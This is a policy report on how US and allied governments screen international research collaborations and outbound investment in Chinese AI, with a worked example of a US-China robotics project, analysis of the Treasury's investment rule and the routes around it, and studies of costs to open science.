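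Export controls have an exemption for fundamental research. The regulations define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology that arises during such research, or results from it, is free of the controls if the researchers intend to publish it. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) explains that this generally permits work even with nationals of countries of concern. The policy dates from NSDD-189, a 1985 directive in which the Reagan administration decided that the government should classify the federally funded research it needs to control and leave the rest as open as possible.

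A laboratory loses this exclusion for a project if its contract lets a company that funds the work veto publication. The company may read a draft to protect a patent or remove its own secrets without affecting the exclusion. The exclusion never covers equipment, and it doesn't cover controlled technology that somebody brings into the project, such as a chip maker's unpublished design. If a team decides to sell its model instead of publishing it, the team loses the exclusion for whatever it keeps secret.

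The export-control exclusion for fundamental research covers only what the partners intend to publish, but nobody can separate that from everything else in a working laboratory. A visiting student learns which experiments failed and how the group tunes its models, and little of that gets into a paper. Most of it isn't on a control list anyway. Research security checks are partly meant to address what visitors learn this way.

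### One project, from application to decision

Suppose a computer scientist at a university in Ohio wants to work with a group at a university in Hangzhou on software that lets a small robot map a damaged building with one camera. Both rescue teams and soldiers could use it. The Ohio group applies for $600,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine. The Hangzhou group pays its own costs and sends a doctoral student to Ohio for a year. The two groups plan to publish everything, including the code.

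**Disclosure.** The Ohio professor lists every appointment and source of research support, at home and abroad, including unpaid posts and visiting students paid by a foreign university. This requirement comes from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021 and the Biden administration kept. Biden's officials also told agencies to require institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run research security programmes. These programmes cover cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls.

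The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 turned parts of this policy into law. It bars members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded projects. These are, broadly, schemes that reward researchers for acts such as passing on intellectual property without permission or hiding a foreign post, and whose sponsor is in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or appears on certain US lists. The Act does not restrict ordinary joint projects and conference talks if the exchange is open and reciprocal. According to Mayer Brown, NSF introduced compulsory security training and restrictions based on these programmes in the year to March 2026.

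The university must separately report gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from countries of concern to NSF, and those worth $250,000 or more in a year from any foreign source to the Education Department. The Education Department opened a new reporting portal at the start of 2026 and brought in the State Department in February to help review the reports. No money passes between Hangzhou and Ohio, so this project adds nothing to either report.

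University staff then look up the Hangzhou university on several government lists. If it is on the Entity List, the usual licence requirement applies to what the Ohio group sends, but the two groups may still write a paper together. If it is on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, this mainly affects defence funding. Congress created that list, named after a provision in the defence authorization act for 2019, to identify foreign institutions linked to problematic activity and malign talent programmes.

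Companies connected to the partner can complicate the search. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to any entity at least half owned by listed entities, as the University of Victoria's *US BIS Issues New 50% Affiliates Rule for Export Controls* (2025) describes. The Association of American Universities warned that institutions unsure who owned a partner would apply for licences as a precaution, and that the resulting delays could derail projects. That November, the department suspended the rule for one year.

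In 2024 NSF announced TRUST, a process for reviewing the risks of research it funds. Its staff ask whether the researchers hold posts with, or get support from, organizations on US lists, whether they have left anything out of their disclosures, and whether the work has foreseeable uses that affect national security. NSF began with quantum research and planned to extend the process to other key technologies, including AI. For the Ohio project, the third question is the difficult one, because a reviewer would have to judge whether the project's software adds much to the mapping software that anyone can already download.

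The Defense Department's system is more formal. Under a 2023 policy, its research offices check the senior researchers on a proposal against a decision matrix, which the department updated in 2025. The matrix covers foreign talent programmes, foreign funding, patents and ties to listed institutions. Officials can then approve the project, reject it or ask for changes. For example, they might tell a researcher to give up a foreign post, or require more frequent reports. The department announced further security measures for fundamental research in early 2026.

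Congress has also limited what the Pentagon may fund. The Association of American Universities (AAU) describes a provision of the 2025 defence act as a ban on funding universities that do fundamental research with entities on the Section 1286 list. The 2026 act extended the provision for a year. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes the limit more narrowly, as applying when an individual receives support from a listed entity. The American Institute of Physics says the provision discourages such grants and lets the department waive it case by case. Because these summaries differ on whom the limit covers and how strict it is, a university lawyer would need to read the statute itself.

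The university's export-control officer would probably conclude that the planned papers and code need no licence. A thermal camera for the Hangzhou robot would probably need one. The officer would also check the grant and any company contracts for clauses that restrict publication or exclude foreign staff, because such clauses may affect the student's access to the laboratory.

A consular officer decides separately whether to give the student a visa. Since June 2020, Proclamation 10043 has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian institutions share technology with the armed forces. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation by September 2020. The department hasn't published a list of the organizations, so the Ohio university can't reliably predict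 the decision. If the officer refuses the visa, the student can't learn in the laboratory, but the groups can still work together by video call and the rest of the project stays the same.

NSF could fund the project as planned, decline it, or first ask for conditions, such as keeping the student away from another project in the same building. There are few published figures on how often US funders refuse projects on security grounds, so it is hard to say how strict these reviews are in practice.

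| Change to the Ohio project | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The Hangzhou university is on the Entity List | The groups can publish together, but controlled equipment and technology need a licence |
| It is on the Section 1286 list, and the Pentagon is the funder | No funding for the joint work without a waiver |
| A company sponsor can veto publication | The exclusion no longer applies, and the student may need a licence to see controlled technology |
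| The professor hides a paid post in Hangzhou | NSF can reject the proposal or end the grant, and the professor may face an investigation |
| The groups share face recordings of thousands of Americans | The Justice Department's rule on bulk data may forbid the transfer or require authorization |

A laboratory can easily overlook the transfers in the last row. The University of California's *Compliance with the Department of Justice Bulk Data Rule* (2026) warns staff that these transfers can happen during routine work, for example when someone stores data on a server abroad.

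### Proposals to forbid more

In 2025 the House of Representatives tried to replace much of this judgement with a ban by adding the SAFE Research Act to its version of the annual defence bill. According to STM's *SAFE Research Act sparks debate over international collaboration*, the act would have denied federal research funding to researchers and institutions that collaborate with "hostile foreign entities". COSSA's *ICYMI* explains that the Defense Department would have kept the list of these entities, and that a researcher or university would have had to cut ties with them for at least five years before becoming eligible again. The Ohio professor could have lost federal funding for unrelated work because of one project in Hangzhou.

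The Senate's version didn't include the act, and negotiators left it out of the final law in December 2025. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credits the omission to a campaign that included a letter from more than 750 scholars. Negotiators also dropped a House provision that would have barred the lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. A separate bill, the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, would forbid federal grants specifically for joint fundamental research with Chinese universities that do defence work. It is narrower because a professor could still work with such a university with other funding.

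The White House may have more success with grant rules. On May 29, 2026, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed to amend the rules that govern federal grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). One new section, quoted in Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026), would forbid using federal funds to support "a bilateral or multilateral collaboration" with a covered foreign country or entity. Under that section, if the Hangzhou university were covered, NSF couldn't fund the joint project even if its reviewers thought it was harmless.

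OMB had aimed for the rule to take effect on October 1, 2026. *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that OMB had received nearly 500,000 comments on the whole package by late July. The rule was still a proposal in early December, and *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) describes scientists' fears that it would undercut peer review. The number of comments is weak evidence of interest in the foreign collaboration section, because the package would also give political appointees more control over grants.

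### How other governments would treat the same project

The EU leaves most of the judgement to universities. In May 2024 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a non-binding recommendation on research security that names no countries. The Council asked states to set up advice services and funders to have applicants assess risks before a project starts. It asked universities to consider the field, the partner, the partner's country and their own weak points. If the Ohio professor worked in Lisbon, the result would depend mostly on the university's assessment and on what the Portuguese funder asked for.

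The UK checks people through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Many foreign students need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can study certain subjects, including parts of computer science, at postgraduate level. Since May 2021, many visiting researchers have needed one too. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and several other allies are exempt. The Hangzhou student would have to describe the planned research and might wait weeks for an answer, but ATAS wouldn't apply if the student stayed in China and worked with a British group online. If the partners transferred a valuable design, the government could still use the Act it used to block the Manchester licence.

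The Guardian reported in 2023 that the UK had refused 1,104 applicants under ATAS in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. The scheme therefore stops a substantial number of people, which the published evidence doesn't show for the American reviews. The government widened the scheme over this period, so the increase doesn't show that officials became stricter with similar applicants.

Canada relies more on a list of institutions. Since May 2024 its federal research funders have refused grants that aim to advance a sensitive technology if any researcher on the grant is affiliated with, or gets support from, a listed institution. The government named about a hundred institutions, most of them Chinese, and the sensitive technologies it listed include AI and robotics. The rule doesn't cover a biologist who only uses existing AI software. A researcher can become eligible by ending the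 affiliation, without the five-year wait in the SAFE Research Act.

Canada has individually assessed research projects with companies since 2021. In roughly the first year, the funder referred 48 applications, about 4 percent of the total, to the security agencies and rejected about two-thirds of them.

The Dutch government plans to screen individuals before they work with particularly sensitive knowledge. In 2025 it published a draft law for consultation that would have a government agency do the screening. The plan resembles ATAS, but the screening would be triggered by access to specific knowledge rather than by a visa application. Dutch universities have objected to the likely workload and hiring delays.

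| Scheme | What officials or universities examine | Who decides | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF's TRUST process | The researchers' ties and disclosures, and possible security uses of the work | NSF | Condition of funding |
| Pentagon's decision matrix | Senior researchers' foreign ties | The defence office that pays | Condition of funding |
| EU recommendation | The project, partner and country | Mostly universities and funders | Voluntary |
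| UK's ATAS | The foreign student or researcher, and the planned work | Foreign Office | Legal requirement |
| Canada's named institutions | The field and current affiliations | Federal funders | Condition of funding |
| Dutch plan | The person who wants access to sensitive knowledge | A government agency | Draft law |

Each of these schemes has a different gap. Funding conditions don't apply when a university pays for the project itself, and visitor screening doesn't cover online work. A group could avoid all the schemes by using its own money and collaborating online, which isn't very hard in machine learning, where the main materials are code and computing time.

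### Two joint institutes that closed

Joint institutes have buildings, permanent staff and students who may spend years with both partners, so politicians can find them more easily than shared papers. Two American universities left such partnerships within about four months of each other.

Georgia Tech ran an institute in Shenzhen with Tianjin University and the city government. The Commerce Department put Tianjin University on the Entity List in December 2020. In May 2024 the House Select Committee on China asked Georgia Tech about its research with the university, including work on semiconductors, and in September Georgia Tech announced that it would leave the institute. It said that Tianjin University had had enough time to get off the list and that the partnership was "no longer tenable", but it didn't say that the institute had leaked anything. About 300 students could finish their degrees.

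The University of Michigan ran an engineering institute with Shanghai Jiao Tong University for nearly two decades. In October 2024 US prosecutors charged five Chinese graduates of the joint programme with misleading investigators about a night-time visit to a military training site in Michigan. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, then urged the university to close the institute, arguing that its research had helped China's defence industry. Michigan ended the partnership in January 2025, citing national security. The charges concerned the visit rather than the institute's research, so they are weak evidence about whether that research helped China's defence industry.

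When the American partner leaves a joint institute, the staff and equipment stay in China, as they do with company laboratories. The American university also loses a way to recruit good students. But it stops lending its reputation to work it can't fully supervise, which may be the best reason to close an institute whose partner has military ties.

Pressure on the remaining institutes has continued. The committee published a report on them in September 2025, and in June 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed denying federal funding to universities with branch campuses in adversarial countries, according to New Kerala's *US Bipartisan Bill Targets Chinese Access to University Research* (2026). The bill would apply whether or not a campus does AI research.

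### Lists of institutions or judgement of each project?

Supporters of strict lists can cite a case that arose without them. In February 2026 two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor. According to Mayer Brown, House investigators alleged that the professor had done NASA-funded research with a scientist at a Chinese university, possibly in breach of a law against such cooperation, while holding a post at a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. About 58 of the professor's joint papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of them were with that centre. The figures suggest that years of individual grant decisions did little to discourage the collaboration, though they don't show that the research helped a weapons programme.

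A list is also cheap and predictable. A small university without a security office can look up a foreign institution, and every applicant who wants to work with that institution gets the same answer. A list can also be fairer to individuals, because officials look at an institution's work instead of guessing a researcher's loyalties from their nationality.

But large universities do many kinds of work, so a ban on a Chinese university listed for its missile laboratory would also stop its hospital from developing software that reads X-rays. Lists also miss any group that works for the army at an unlisted university. AAVMC (2025), an association of veterinary colleges, feared that the SAFE Research Act's broad requirements would end all engagement with universities in countries such as China, including unlisted ones.

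AAU argued that the existing reviews were working and that the act would duplicate and contradict them. In a letter that AIP quotes, AAU and another university association praised the Pentagon's project-by-project analysis because it allows collaborations that show where China is already ahead. Universities want to keep their partners and their freedom to choose them, so their view that the current system works isn't independent evidence. Their argument about learning from China is stronger, because a list of institutions doesn't account for which side would gain more from a project.

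The same letter says that federal agencies are losing many of the staff who handle research security, which is a problem for the universities' own case. Judging projects individually requires people who understand both the technology and the partner. Without them, reviewers may approve projects they haven't properly examined or delay projects until the researchers give up. A list needs fewer people, though somebody still has to keep it accurate.

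The two methods can work together. A government could refuse to fund joint AI research with a short list of institutions whose main purpose is military, allow rare exceptions, and have its reviewers focus on everyone else. The Pentagon's current system is fairly close to this. The case for a list weakens as it grows to include ordinary universities with one defence laboratory, because the institution's name is then a poorer guide to any particular project.

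Reviewers of AI projects would also need better questions. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few existing tools deal with the risks specific to a technology. They suggest asking whether a project would advance dangerous capabilities, give a rival a relative advantage, expose sensitive information or create an opening for sabotage. On this basis, they think research on verification (ways to check what others are doing with AI) and on shared protocols is suitable for cooperation between rivals. For the robot project, a reviewer would ask whether the Hangzhou group also works for a maker of military drones, and whether the new code does anything that published code can't.

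## What investment controls catch and what they miss

In the first 21 months of the 2025 rule, investors sent the U.S. Treasury Department about 100 notifications, or roughly five a month. The department had planned for several times as many. It says the notifications came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors, and covered both chips and AI.

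### Notifications against the forecast

The Treasury made its forecast when estimating what the 2024 final rule would cost investors. It used PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments, which showed 180 American investors making about 318 deals in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology between 2021 and 2023, or 106 a year. PitchBook misses some deals, so the Treasury treated 106 as a lower bound and tripled it. In its draft, it had only doubled the figure, but commenters complained that this was too low, and one thought the true impact would be at least ten times the estimate. To get a theoretical maximum, the Treasury then assumed that investors would have to report all of these deals.

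| What was counted | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| American deals in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, in PitchBook | 2021 to 2023 | 106 |
| The Treasury's upper estimate of notifications | Forecast made in 2024 | 318 |
| Notifications received, for AI and chips | January 2025 to October 2026 | About 57 |

The actual pace is a little over half the PitchBook average and less than a fifth of the upper estimate. PitchBook's definition of AI has no tests for compute or intended use, so its count includes some deals that the rule bans and others that investors don't have to report. Some investors may also have failed to report. The gap therefore doesn't show that the rule halved American investment. However, 100 notifications may represent fewer than 100 investments, because two American funds that join the same round must each file, and a convertible note can require two reports.

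It would be more useful to compare the AI notifications with all American deals in Chinese AI over the same 21 months. This can't be done with the published figures, because the Treasury combines AI and chips in one total, and commercial databases don't use the rule's definitions.

### One penalty

The only penalty the Treasury has announced under the programme is Amidi's $200,000 fine. It imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on October 7 (Simpson Thacher, *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*, 2026), about two weeks before it proposed the broader rule. The Treasury did not forbid the investment or accuse the Chinese company of misconduct, and it did not explain how it calculated the fine (方, *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰*, 2026). There is no publicly known case of the Treasury forcing an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

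More enforcement may be happening in private. Officials were already contacting investors in spring 2025, according to Mondaq's *Outbound enforcement has started*. A former Treasury official said that officials had signalled months earlier that they would enforce the rule as written. The U.S. Treasury Department says in its 2026 proposal that it has been closely monitoring unreported or potentially prohibited investments.

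One fine in 21 months could mean that nearly everyone complied or that the Treasury missed most violations. The number of fines is also a poor guide to enforcement. CFIUS opened dozens of inquiries into unreported deals in 2025 and found that some companies had broken the rules, but it imposed no monetary penalties, according to the law firm Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report: Key Statistics and Trends*.

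The Amidi case shows that the Treasury can find a stake of only $92,478 that one Chinese company bought in another. Purchases like this may be easier to trace because China's public company register lists shareholders. A stake in a Cayman Islands parent company leaves less of a public record, so the Treasury may have more trouble finding investments in the offshore structures that many Chinese start-ups use.

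The COINS Act should produce better figures. It requires the Treasury to send Congress an annual report with a list of notifications and information on enforcement, according to JD Supra, and officials must testify each year. The Congressional Research Service says the first report is due by June 2027. Outsiders could learn more about detection if the Treasury also checked a random sample of funds that had filed nothing and published how many should have filed.

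### The deals that nobody made

Notifications record only deals that went ahead. If a fund reads the rule, decides a Shanghai start-up is too much trouble and invests in Bangalore instead, it has nothing to report, and neither does a fund that obeys a ban. So a low number of notifications could mean that the rule deters a lot of investment, or that there was little investment left to deter.

Compliance costs probably discourage some legal deals. The Treasury estimated that understanding the rule, checking the target and filing a report would take up to 100 hours per deal. Its totals work out to between about $13,000 and $29,000 a deal. That would be 14 to 31 percent of a stake the size of Amidi's, but about 0.1 percent of a $20 million stake. The burden is therefore heaviest on small early investments, where the investor's advice may matter most.

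The Treasury expected companies to abandon permitted deals in only "a very small number of cases". It reasoned that an investor who expected a much better return from the Chinese company than elsewhere would accept the extra cost. Investors who abandon a deal may therefore lose little, but the Chinese company could lose an adviser it can't easily replace.

To count the missing deals, a researcher would need data on all funding rounds in China from before and after the rule, including each investor's nationality. In a hypothetical case, American investors made 100 deals a year in Chinese AI before the rule and 50 afterwards, while their deals in Chinese medical companies, which the rule did not cover, fell from 100 to 70. If general caution about China had the same effect on both, American AI deals would have fallen to about 70 without the rule. The remaining drop of 20 deals a year could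 then be due to the rule.

European investors would provide a second check. If they also cut back on Chinese AI more than on Chinese medicine, the cause was probably something other than the investment programme, such as the chip controls. The effect would still be hard to date, because President Biden announced the programme in August 2023 and some funds must have left before any rule applied. The comparison will also get harder if the Treasury adopts its proposal, which WilmerHale notes would extend the ban to much of Chinese biotechnology.

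The Treasury may soon collect some of the missing information itself. Under the COINS Act, investors will be able to ask in advance whether a deal is banned, and officials could count how many then drop the deal. That count would leave out investors who dropped a deal without asking.

### American money before and after 2021

The best baseline is a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which used Crunchbase, another commercial database, to trace investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. It found that 167 American investors took part in 401 deals, Reuters reported. Those deals made up 17 percent of all investments in Chinese AI companies and raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the total.

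For the last figure, CSET counted the full value of every funding round that included an American investor. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million went into the total. CSET could not determine how much of the money was American, as DP Tribune's *US firms pumping billions into China's AI sector* explains. People often misread the figure as the amount Americans invested. KrASIA's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors*, for example, says that American investors "funneled" more than $40 billion into Chinese AI. If Americans supplied a third of the money in these rounds on average, their share of all funding would have been about 12 percent rather than 37.

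The investments went to 251 companies, and 91 percent of the investments were venture capital for early-stage companies. The most active American investor was GGV Capital, a Californian venture firm with 43 investments, ahead of the investment arms of Qualcomm and Intel. According to 英为财情's *报告显示,美国投资者向中国的人工智能领域投入了数十亿资金*, CSET found only one American-funded company developing AI for military or public safety uses.

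That finding weakens the claim that American investors were directly financing Chinese weapons. It is weaker evidence against the broader worry behind Biden's order, that the Chinese state could later call on civilian companies. Companies with military customers also have good reason to omit them from the public descriptions that a database relies on.

American investors were leaving China before the rule took effect. According to PitchBook, American venture investment in China across all industries fell about 70 percent, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022. In 2023 Sequoia Capital announced that its Chinese business would become a separate firm, now called HSG, and GGV decided to split its American and Asian businesses. The Information's *Founders Fund, Khosla Ventures Visit China as Country’s AI Prowess Rises* attributes the retreat to worsening relations between the two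 countries. China's crackdown on its own internet companies and its weaker economy probably contributed too.

So the rule can't have caused most of the fall. Some investors may have left because they expected restrictions, and Sequoia separated from its Chinese arm while a congressional committee was scrutinizing it. Political pressure may therefore have contributed more to the fall than the regulation that followed.

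There is less data for the period since 2025. In January 2026, before the Treasury proposed its broad ban, Egan and colleagues did not expect the COINS Act to have a major effect on investment flows. Rhodium Group says the proposal should make companies hesitate if they had taken President Trump's deal-making with Beijing as a sign that they could form new partnerships in AI and robotics. Rhodium's comment suggests that some American firms still want to invest, even though many venture funds have pulled out.

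### Did American investors make a difference?

No published study appears to compare Chinese AI companies that lost American investors with similar companies that kept them or never had any. A simple comparison of companies with and without American backing would be misleading, because good investors choose companies that are already promising. Benchmark invested in Manus a few weeks after its agent had attracted worldwide attention, so Manus's later growth is weak evidence of what Benchmark added.

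The closest good evidence comes from the United States. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring* (2016), Shai Bernstein, Xavier Giroud and Richard Townsend used data on more than 20,000 American companies with venture funding to study what happened when a new airline route shortened the journey between a company and its main investor. The investor had already chosen the company, so the new route made it easier for the two to meet without changing which companies got money. Companies with a new route produced about 3 percent more patents than companies without one, and each patent received about 6 percent more citations. They were also slightly more likely to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer.

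This supports the Treasury's view that an investor's involvement helps a company beyond the money. But the effects were modest, and patents are a poor measure of progress in AI because companies often publish their methods or keep them secret instead. The study also compared different amounts of contact from the same investor, so it doesn't measure the effect of losing an American investor, whom a Chinese company may be able to replace with a Chinese one who visits just as often.

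A second study, *Investing with the Government* by Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu, helps assess whether Chinese state money is a good replacement. The researchers ran an experiment with Chinese venture capital and private equity firms. They showed fund managers profiles of hypothetical investors with randomly varied features, and promised to use the managers' answers to match them with real investors. On average, private managers preferred investors without government ties, and the best-performing managers had the strongest preference. Their main concern was political interference in their decisions.

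State money may therefore come with disadvantages that American money doesn't have. But the experiment measured what fund managers wanted, not how the start-ups they financed later performed. It also doesn't apply to private Chinese investors, who are the more natural replacement for an American venture fund.

A study of the outbound rule could start with Chinese AI companies that had American backers in mid-2023. Researchers could match each one with a company of the same age, size and product that had only Chinese backers, then compare their later funding, hiring and models. Even well-matched companies could differ in ways the data don't show, such as how much they depended on foreign customers. The splits at Sequoia and GGV also complicate the comparison, because many Chinese companies kept the same advisers under a new firm name, and it isn't clear that they really lost their American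 investor.

### Seven routes around the rule

The exception for publicly traded shares leaves open the largest route for money. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a year after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. An American fund can still buy its listed shares unless separate sanctions apply. The seller is usually another shareholder, so Zhipu doesn't receive the money directly. But demand for the shares lets early Chinese backers sell theirs and put the proceeds into the next start-up. This matters because venture investors now plan their exits when they invest.

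When controls bar an American fund from a deal, investors from other countries can take its place. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu. The US Treasury Department acknowledged that such replacements may happen, including by investors from countries that are not US allies, and that it could not estimate how often. Its main response is to persuade allies to adopt similar controls, which would not stop a Saudi fund whose government sees no reason to adopt them.

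Relocation worked for Manus under the American rules, although China later undid its sale. A company doesn't have to move all its staff to stay outside those rules. A start-up could have its headquarters and main business in Singapore and mostly non-Chinese shareholders, but spend 40 percent of its budget on a subsidiary in Shenzhen, where its best engineers train its models. As long as the subsidiary accounts for no more than half of each of the four financial measures in the 2025 rule, an American can buy shares in the Singaporean parent without reporting it, and the investor's money and advice can still reach the team in Shenzhen.

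Licensing is another way to pass on technology without an investment. The outbound rule would apply to AMD's deal with THATIC today because the deal used joint ventures. The rule would normally not apply if AMD had instead licensed its processor designs to THATIC and sold it engineering help under a consulting contract. Export controls failed to stop the transfer in the actual deal.

Chinese companies can also hire the people whose knowledge they want. In early 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, to lead its basic AI research. Someone with his experience can teach a company more about training large models than a venture capitalist who attends quarterly board meetings. The outbound rule doesn't restrict such hiring. Other laws protect trade secrets and listed technology, but they don't stop people from using their general skills.

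A company that can't buy advanced chips may be able to rent them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Investment controls don't cover renting, which is a purchase of services, so any limit has to come from export controls. Once a company has the staff and the chips, it may also need little outside money for a single training run, by the standards of AI investment. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, assuming 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour and excluding salaries, earlier experiments and failed attempts.

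Anyone can download an openly released model without an investor, a contract or a visa. In 2024, researchers from institutes including parts of China's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for military questions built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to stop people who already had the files. A developer that starts from a free model avoids most of the cost of training one, so it needs less of the capital that the outbound rule restricts.

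The Treasury's 2026 proposal would ban investment in many more companies, but it would close few of these routes.

| Route | Would the 2026 proposal close it? | Other US measures that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares | No, the Associated Press reports that it excludes stock purchases | Sanctions on particular companies |
| Other countries' investors | No, apart from wider duties on American executives | Diplomatic pressure on allies |
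| Relocation | Partly, through its tests of control and main business activities | Export controls on American technology that moves with the company |
| Licensing | No | Export controls, if the technology is listed |
| Hiring | No | Export controls and trade secret law |
| Rented computing power | No | Export controls on chips |
| Openly released models | No | Hardly any, because published technology is mostly exempt |

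These routes don't all defeat the purpose of the rule. Listed shares bring in money with almost no advice, and a new employee brings knowledge but no money. An American venture investor supplies both, along with contacts and reputation, and a start-up would have to combine several routes to get the same things. Large companies such as ByteDance can do that easily, but a five-person start-up probably can't.

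### Does China need American investors?

There is a strong case that restricting American investment doesn't leave Chinese AI companies short of capital. They raised more than 300 billion yuan ($44.7 billion) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). That six-month total exceeds the combined value of all the rounds with American participation that CSET found over seven years. The head of one Chinese venture firm said that start-ups now set their own price and give investors as little as three days to accept it.

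Robotics, the field in which the Treasury imposed its first fine, is also well funded. *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom* (Liao, 2026) reports that China's robotics funding has overtaken that of the United States. Another investor could almost certainly have supplied the $92,478 that Amidi's fund put into Noematrix.

Some of China's best AI work never depended on American investors. DeepSeek developed V3 with money from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder. Chinese models also improved rapidly in the years after American venture investment collapsed. This shows that China could make progress without American venture money, though its models might have improved even faster with it.

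The opposite case is that the totals hide a shortage of funding. China Money Network's *China’s AI Sector Faces Funding Challenges Amid Growing Competition* (2026), which summarizes a commentary in Fortune, calls funding a major obstacle for Chinese AI. It says American AI companies received more than $380 billion in venture funding between 2023 and 2026, far more than their Chinese rivals, and that Chinese state funds favour later-stage companies. On this account, Chinese start-ups go public early because they urgently need cash. The commentary recommends Hong Kong's finance industry, which would profit from more listings, as part of the solution.

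Both descriptions can be true, because investors may compete fiercely for a few dozen well-known companies while a young team without a famous founder struggles to raise anything. Chinese companies that are outspent by American rivals also don't necessarily need American money, since they could close the gap with capital from elsewhere. If they list early because they are short of cash, the exception for public shares matters more, because it allows Americans to buy those shares.

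The better reply is that American investors offer more than money. A Chinese investor can invest as much as an American fund but may not be able to introduce a founder to customers in California, recruit engineers abroad or reassure a foreign buyer. Benchmark's name helped to present Manus as an international company, and Manus later found an American buyer. CSET's figures fit this argument because nearly all the American deals were at the early stage, when founders have the least experience and the fewest contacts.

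But this advantage has probably shrunk since CSET's study period. HSG, which invested in Manus before Benchmark did, has Sequoia's former Chinese team and much of the experience Sequoia built up in China. China now has many founders who have built large technology companies and can advise the next generation. American contacts are also worth less to a company that US restrictions and political suspicion would keep out of the American market.

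American help therefore seems most valuable to young Chinese companies that want to sell abroad. It seems least valuable to those that work mainly for the Chinese state or army, which have little use for customers in California and can get money from Chinese backers. The controls may thus do the most damage to companies that Washington has little reason to worry about. But a young company can later take on military work, and what an investor taught it about hiring and management would be just as useful then.

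The rule is also weakest at stopping the help that is hardest to replace. American venture capitalists who have cut their investment in China still travel there for several weeks at a time to meet founders, according to The Information. They presumably go mainly to learn what Chinese companies are doing, which may benefit the United States. But they also answer founders' questions and make introductions, and the rule doesn't cover that help when it comes without an investment.

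## What the controls cost open research

Controls on foreign ties can end joint projects or keep them from starting. They can also lead researchers to leave the country, stay away from it or move to a safer topic, and people who still do the research may stop sharing their results. Several good studies measure these effects, but none measures the effect of an investment rule. They examine American investigations of scientists and general tension with China, mostly outside AI.

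In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that it ended in 2022. The same year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, started asking universities about scientists who had not disclosed foreign support. By July 2021 the NIH cases made public involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and about nine in ten concerned China.

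### Collaborations that end

Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, compared how the output of two groups of American life scientists changed after 2018. The first group was 35,140 lead researchers who had published with a co-author in China between 2010 and 2014, and the second was 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. Comparing the groups removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally.

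The number of papers by the first group in PubMed, the main medical database, fell by about 2 percent relative to the second group's. Citations to the first group's papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and Chinese partners. The scientists struggled to replace their Chinese partners with people in other countries.

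The scientists with Chinese co-authors outnumbered those in the disclosed NIH cases by more than 160 to 1, so most of the people affected were probably never under investigation. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom had become less willing to start new projects with partners in China. A project can take years to produce a paper, so data that end in 2021 may miss much of this loss.

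*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) makes the reverse comparison, following 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors and 17,858 who had relied heavily on Europeans. After 2018, the first group's citations fell by about 6 percent relative to the second group's, and their papers in leading journals by about 9 percent. Researchers in the first group found new co-authors as often as before, but the average co-author had a weaker publication record.

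The Chinese researchers became less likely to publish with new or recent American co-authors, but slightly more likely to publish with those they had known for over five years. Much of the cost may therefore lie in partnerships that never formed, which nobody can count directly.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in leading journals in 2021, rather than 60,000, if they had not lost the collaborations. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure and describe the national effect as modest because China's output kept growing. They also cite a study with a similar design that found a considerably smaller effect, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

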